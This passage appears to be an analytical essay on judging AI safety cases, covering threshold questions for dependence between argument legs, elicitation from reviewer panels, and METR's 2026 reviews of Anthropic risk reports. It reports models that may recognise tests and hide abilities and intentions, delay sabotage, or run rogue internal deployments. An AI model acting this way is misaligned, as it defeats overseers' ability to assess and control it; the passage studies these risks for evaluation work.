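Graydon and Holloway found little evidence for the methods. One group of researchers tested its method on 31 master's students. The method's results differed from the students' assessments by up to about one step on a five-point scale, and when students assessed the same argument twice, their two assessments differed by nearly as much. But the researchers had tuned the method using the same students' answers. Another group surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway doubt that the experts could have known whether it would.

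Most of these failures come from formulas that pool many scores, but calculating the joint doubt in two legs takes only one multiplication. If the evidence for the safeguards collapsed completely, the reviewer's joint doubt would correctly rise to 0.05, her entire doubt in the inability leg. The objection to the inputs still stands, though. Graydon and Holloway point out that nobody has identified a trustworthy source for such figures, and that readers may trust a number more than an equally uncertain sentence.

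Verbal judgments have problems too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite David Spiegelhalter's account of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which differing interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure. They also give an example of the problems with numbers, the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the O-ring seals at low temperatures. Graydon and Holloway don't show that verbal judgments are more accurate than numerical ones. A reviewer who writes that two legs "provide defence in depth" has also made a judgment about dependence, but her readers can't tell how strong a dependence she would accept.

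Graydon and Holloway also complain that few of the methods come with a decision rule. A confidence of 80% means little to someone who doesn't know whether 80% is enough. Starting from the decision avoids this problem and makes the reviewer's task easier.

### A threshold instead of an estimate

In the running example, the joint doubt is 0.05 multiplied by the chance that the safeguards leg is false if the inability leg is. It stays below 0.02 if that chance is below 40% (0.02/0.05). The analyst can therefore ask: "Suppose the model could carry out the attack. Is your probability that the safeguards would fail to stop it above or below 40%?" A reviewer who can't choose between 15% and 35% can still confidently answer "below."

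The table keeps the doubts at 0.10 and 0.05 and changes the tolerable joint doubt.

| Tolerable joint doubt | Highest acceptable chance that the safeguards leg is false if the inability leg is | What the reviewer must judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | Nothing, since the bound is enough |
| 0.03 | 60% | Whether the dependence is very strong |
| 0.02 | 40% | Whether the dependence is strong |
| 0.01 | 20% | Whether the dependence is more than slight |
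| 0.005 | 10% | Whether there is any positive dependence at all |
| 0.001 | 2% | Whether the safeguards are more reliable when the model is capable |

An analyst can often skip the elicitation. If the tolerable joint doubt is 0.05 or more, the bound is enough to accept the case. If it is below 0.005, the case fails even with independent legs, unless the developer can show negative dependence. The reviewer's judgment matters only between those values, and she needs to give an estimate only if she is unsure whether the joint doubt is above or below the tolerable level.

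Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar approach for subclaims whose correlation nobody knows. The analyst calculates the result under several assumptions and investigates further if the results differ significantly. In their example, two legs that each give 49% confidence together give 74% if they are independent, and anything from 49% to 98% if they may not be. The threshold question also identifies the point at which the difference begins to matter.

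Someone still has to choose the tolerable joint doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a calculation that helps, which treats the overall risk as a weighted average of the risk if the safety argument is right and the risk if it is wrong. Suppose a regulator will accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in 100,000, and the chance is one in 2,000 if both legs are false and negligible otherwise. The tolerable joint doubt is then 0.02. If the regulator instead used Buhl and colleagues' illustrative figure of one in ten million, it would be 0.0002, and the threshold would fall to 0.4%. The example fails that test unless the reviewer thinks the legs are almost never false together.

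The threshold also depends on the separate doubts, which are rough estimates. If the reviewer's doubt about the inability leg were 0.08 instead of 0.05, the threshold would fall from 40% to 25%. An analyst should therefore ask how far the doubts could move before the reviewer's answer stopped being enough. If she would say "below 25%" as well as "below 40%", the case has some margin.

Mentioning 40% may influence her answer, so the analyst could ask about 10%, 25%, 40%, 60% and 80% in random order, and not reveal the tolerable joint doubt until she has finished. Her answers would also show roughly where her estimate lies, which matters when the analyst combines the judgments of a panel. Suppose five reviewers agree on the doubt about each argument separately, but put the conditional probability at 30%, 30%, 30%, 35% and 95%. Four of the five would vote that it is below 40%, so the case would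 pass a vote. But the average is 44%, which gives a joint doubt of 0.022, so the case would fail if the analyst used the average.

Graydon and Holloway suggest testing any method of this kind by checking whether different people who apply it to the same argument reach similar results. Two panels could assess the same safety case separately, and if their estimates fell on opposite sides of the threshold, the developer would know not to rely on either. The panels could also assess two differently written versions of the case. Agreement wouldn't prove the panels right, since a method that always reports medium confidence would also produce agreement, but the test can be run without waiting for a model to fail.

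### What outside reviewers see, and what they report

The research non-profit METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which serve some of the same purposes as safety cases. To review a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, METR (2026) received an unredacted version and other internal material. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the subclaims weak without more analysis. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Incident-free use also quickly shrinks Bishop and colleagues' bound, but in both cases the evidence would be misleading if the model were waiting to commit sabotage later.

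METR's main disagreement was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. METR thought this might have weakened the alignment assessment's results. A model that recognises tests could also hide both its abilities and its intentions, which was the shared cause in the earlier worked example.

A second Anthropic report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had Anthropic's internal review, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating research, and the questions from a staff survey. They also had the passages Anthropic had redacted and its answers to more than two dozen questions, both from the sabotage review. METR's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI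 also promises access to source code.

In the R&D review, METR rates the reasoning behind each claim as sufficient or as having significant or critical issues, and says whether it agrees with the claim. It gives no probability of its own and no figure for dependence.

Yet Anthropic's argument relies on a judgment about how capabilities in different fields are related. The company looked mainly at whether the model could automate AI research, which it treats as an "early proxy" for other fields. On this view, a model that can't automate AI research probably can't automate dangerous research in other fields, such as biology. METR thought this was likely correct but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. It marked itself "uncertain" on whether Anthropic's finding about AI research was enough to call the overall risk low. A reviewer could have answered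 a threshold question: "Suppose the model can't automate AI research. Is your probability that it could automate dangerous research in some other field above or below 1%?"

Anthropic's staff survey included a threshold, but it was far too high. The company asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%. METR points out that someone who chose it might have meant anything from 0% to 50%, which can't support a conclusion that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people give any percentage. Its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity also led it to doubt that respondents would be well calibrated.

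METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and it studied the models' capabilities (the inability leg), their alignment (the propensity leg) and the companies' monitoring (the safeguards leg). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This means the inability and propensity legs may both be false, but "plausibly" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

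A reviewer who studies all three subjects together is well placed to judge how they depend on one another, but she could also make one mistake that affects her assessment of all three.

### Double failures rarely score anyone

Suppose a reviewer puts the joint doubt at 0.02 for each of 20 unrelated safety cases. If she is right, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 has a double failure. If the legs are completely dependent and the true figure is 0.05, the chance is still 36%. Seeing no double failures in 20 cases would be only weak evidence for her estimate, and she may not review that many in her career.

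Her answer to the threshold question is even harder to score. It concerns what happens when the inability leg is false, so only those cases can test it, about one in 20 if her doubt of 0.05 is accurate. However, failures of one leg are more common than failures of both. Whenever someone shows that a model could do something its developer had ruled out, the reviewer's organisation could check whether the safeguards would have held and record how the result compares with her answer. Over many models, this would build up a record of conditional answers without waiting for a catastrophe. The record would be biased, like any record of overturned findings, but better than nothing.

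### The model may change before the review appears

METR's official R&D review took nine weeks, from 6 March 2026 to publication on 8 May. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 14 April. The risk report and the review cover Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

Some developers try to cover later models in advance. METR (2025) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in which Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. A reviewer's judgment of dependence could also cover later models if she states what would change it. Her view that the two legs share a contractor may still apply to a new model, but her doubt about the inability leg probably won't.

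The threshold makes it easy to see when an old answer is out of date. Suppose a more capable model raises the doubt in the inability leg from 0.05 to 0.30 and leaves the doubt in the safeguards leg at 0.10. If the tolerable joint doubt is 0.02, the threshold falls from 40% to about 7%. That is below the 10% she would give if the legs were independent, so the case fails and nobody needs to ask her about dependence again.

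If developers adopt OpenAI's proposal to make structured safety documentation a condition for continuing a training run, reviewers would have to judge a model that changes while they work. They couldn't run a full elicitation at every checkpoint, but an analyst could update the two doubts and recalculate the threshold each time.

### Pressure towards a passing number

Anthropic's survey shows how respondents can come under pressure without anyone intending it. Anthropic put ASL-4, a level in its scale of AI risk, in the title and told employees in the first line that their answers would help the company rule that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no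 reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that people may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey.

Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. METR left the objection out of its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. An elicitation about dependence would have the same problem if the facilitator questioned only the reviewers whose answers were too high to pass. A facilitator can reduce the risk by following up with everyone, or with a random selection that includes low answers.

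Outside reviewers have incentives of their own. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens to cover their use. A reviewer who needs access for the next assessment may hesitate to fail a developer now. METR's published criticism suggests that it is still willing to object. It called the evidence in the R&D report inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. Still, it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both 2026 reviews.

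METR's nondisclosure agreement also let Anthropic review the R&D text before publication, mainly to redact sensitive information. Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic could veto the whole review as well. Anthropic redacted nothing and allowed publication. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never came out. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer's control to redactions.

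A reviewer who knows that the limit is 40% also knows which answer will please her client, so publishing the threshold creates a temptation that an open question doesn't. An auditor can check whether the answers bunch just below the limit, but with a panel of five, three answers of 35% could easily be honest.
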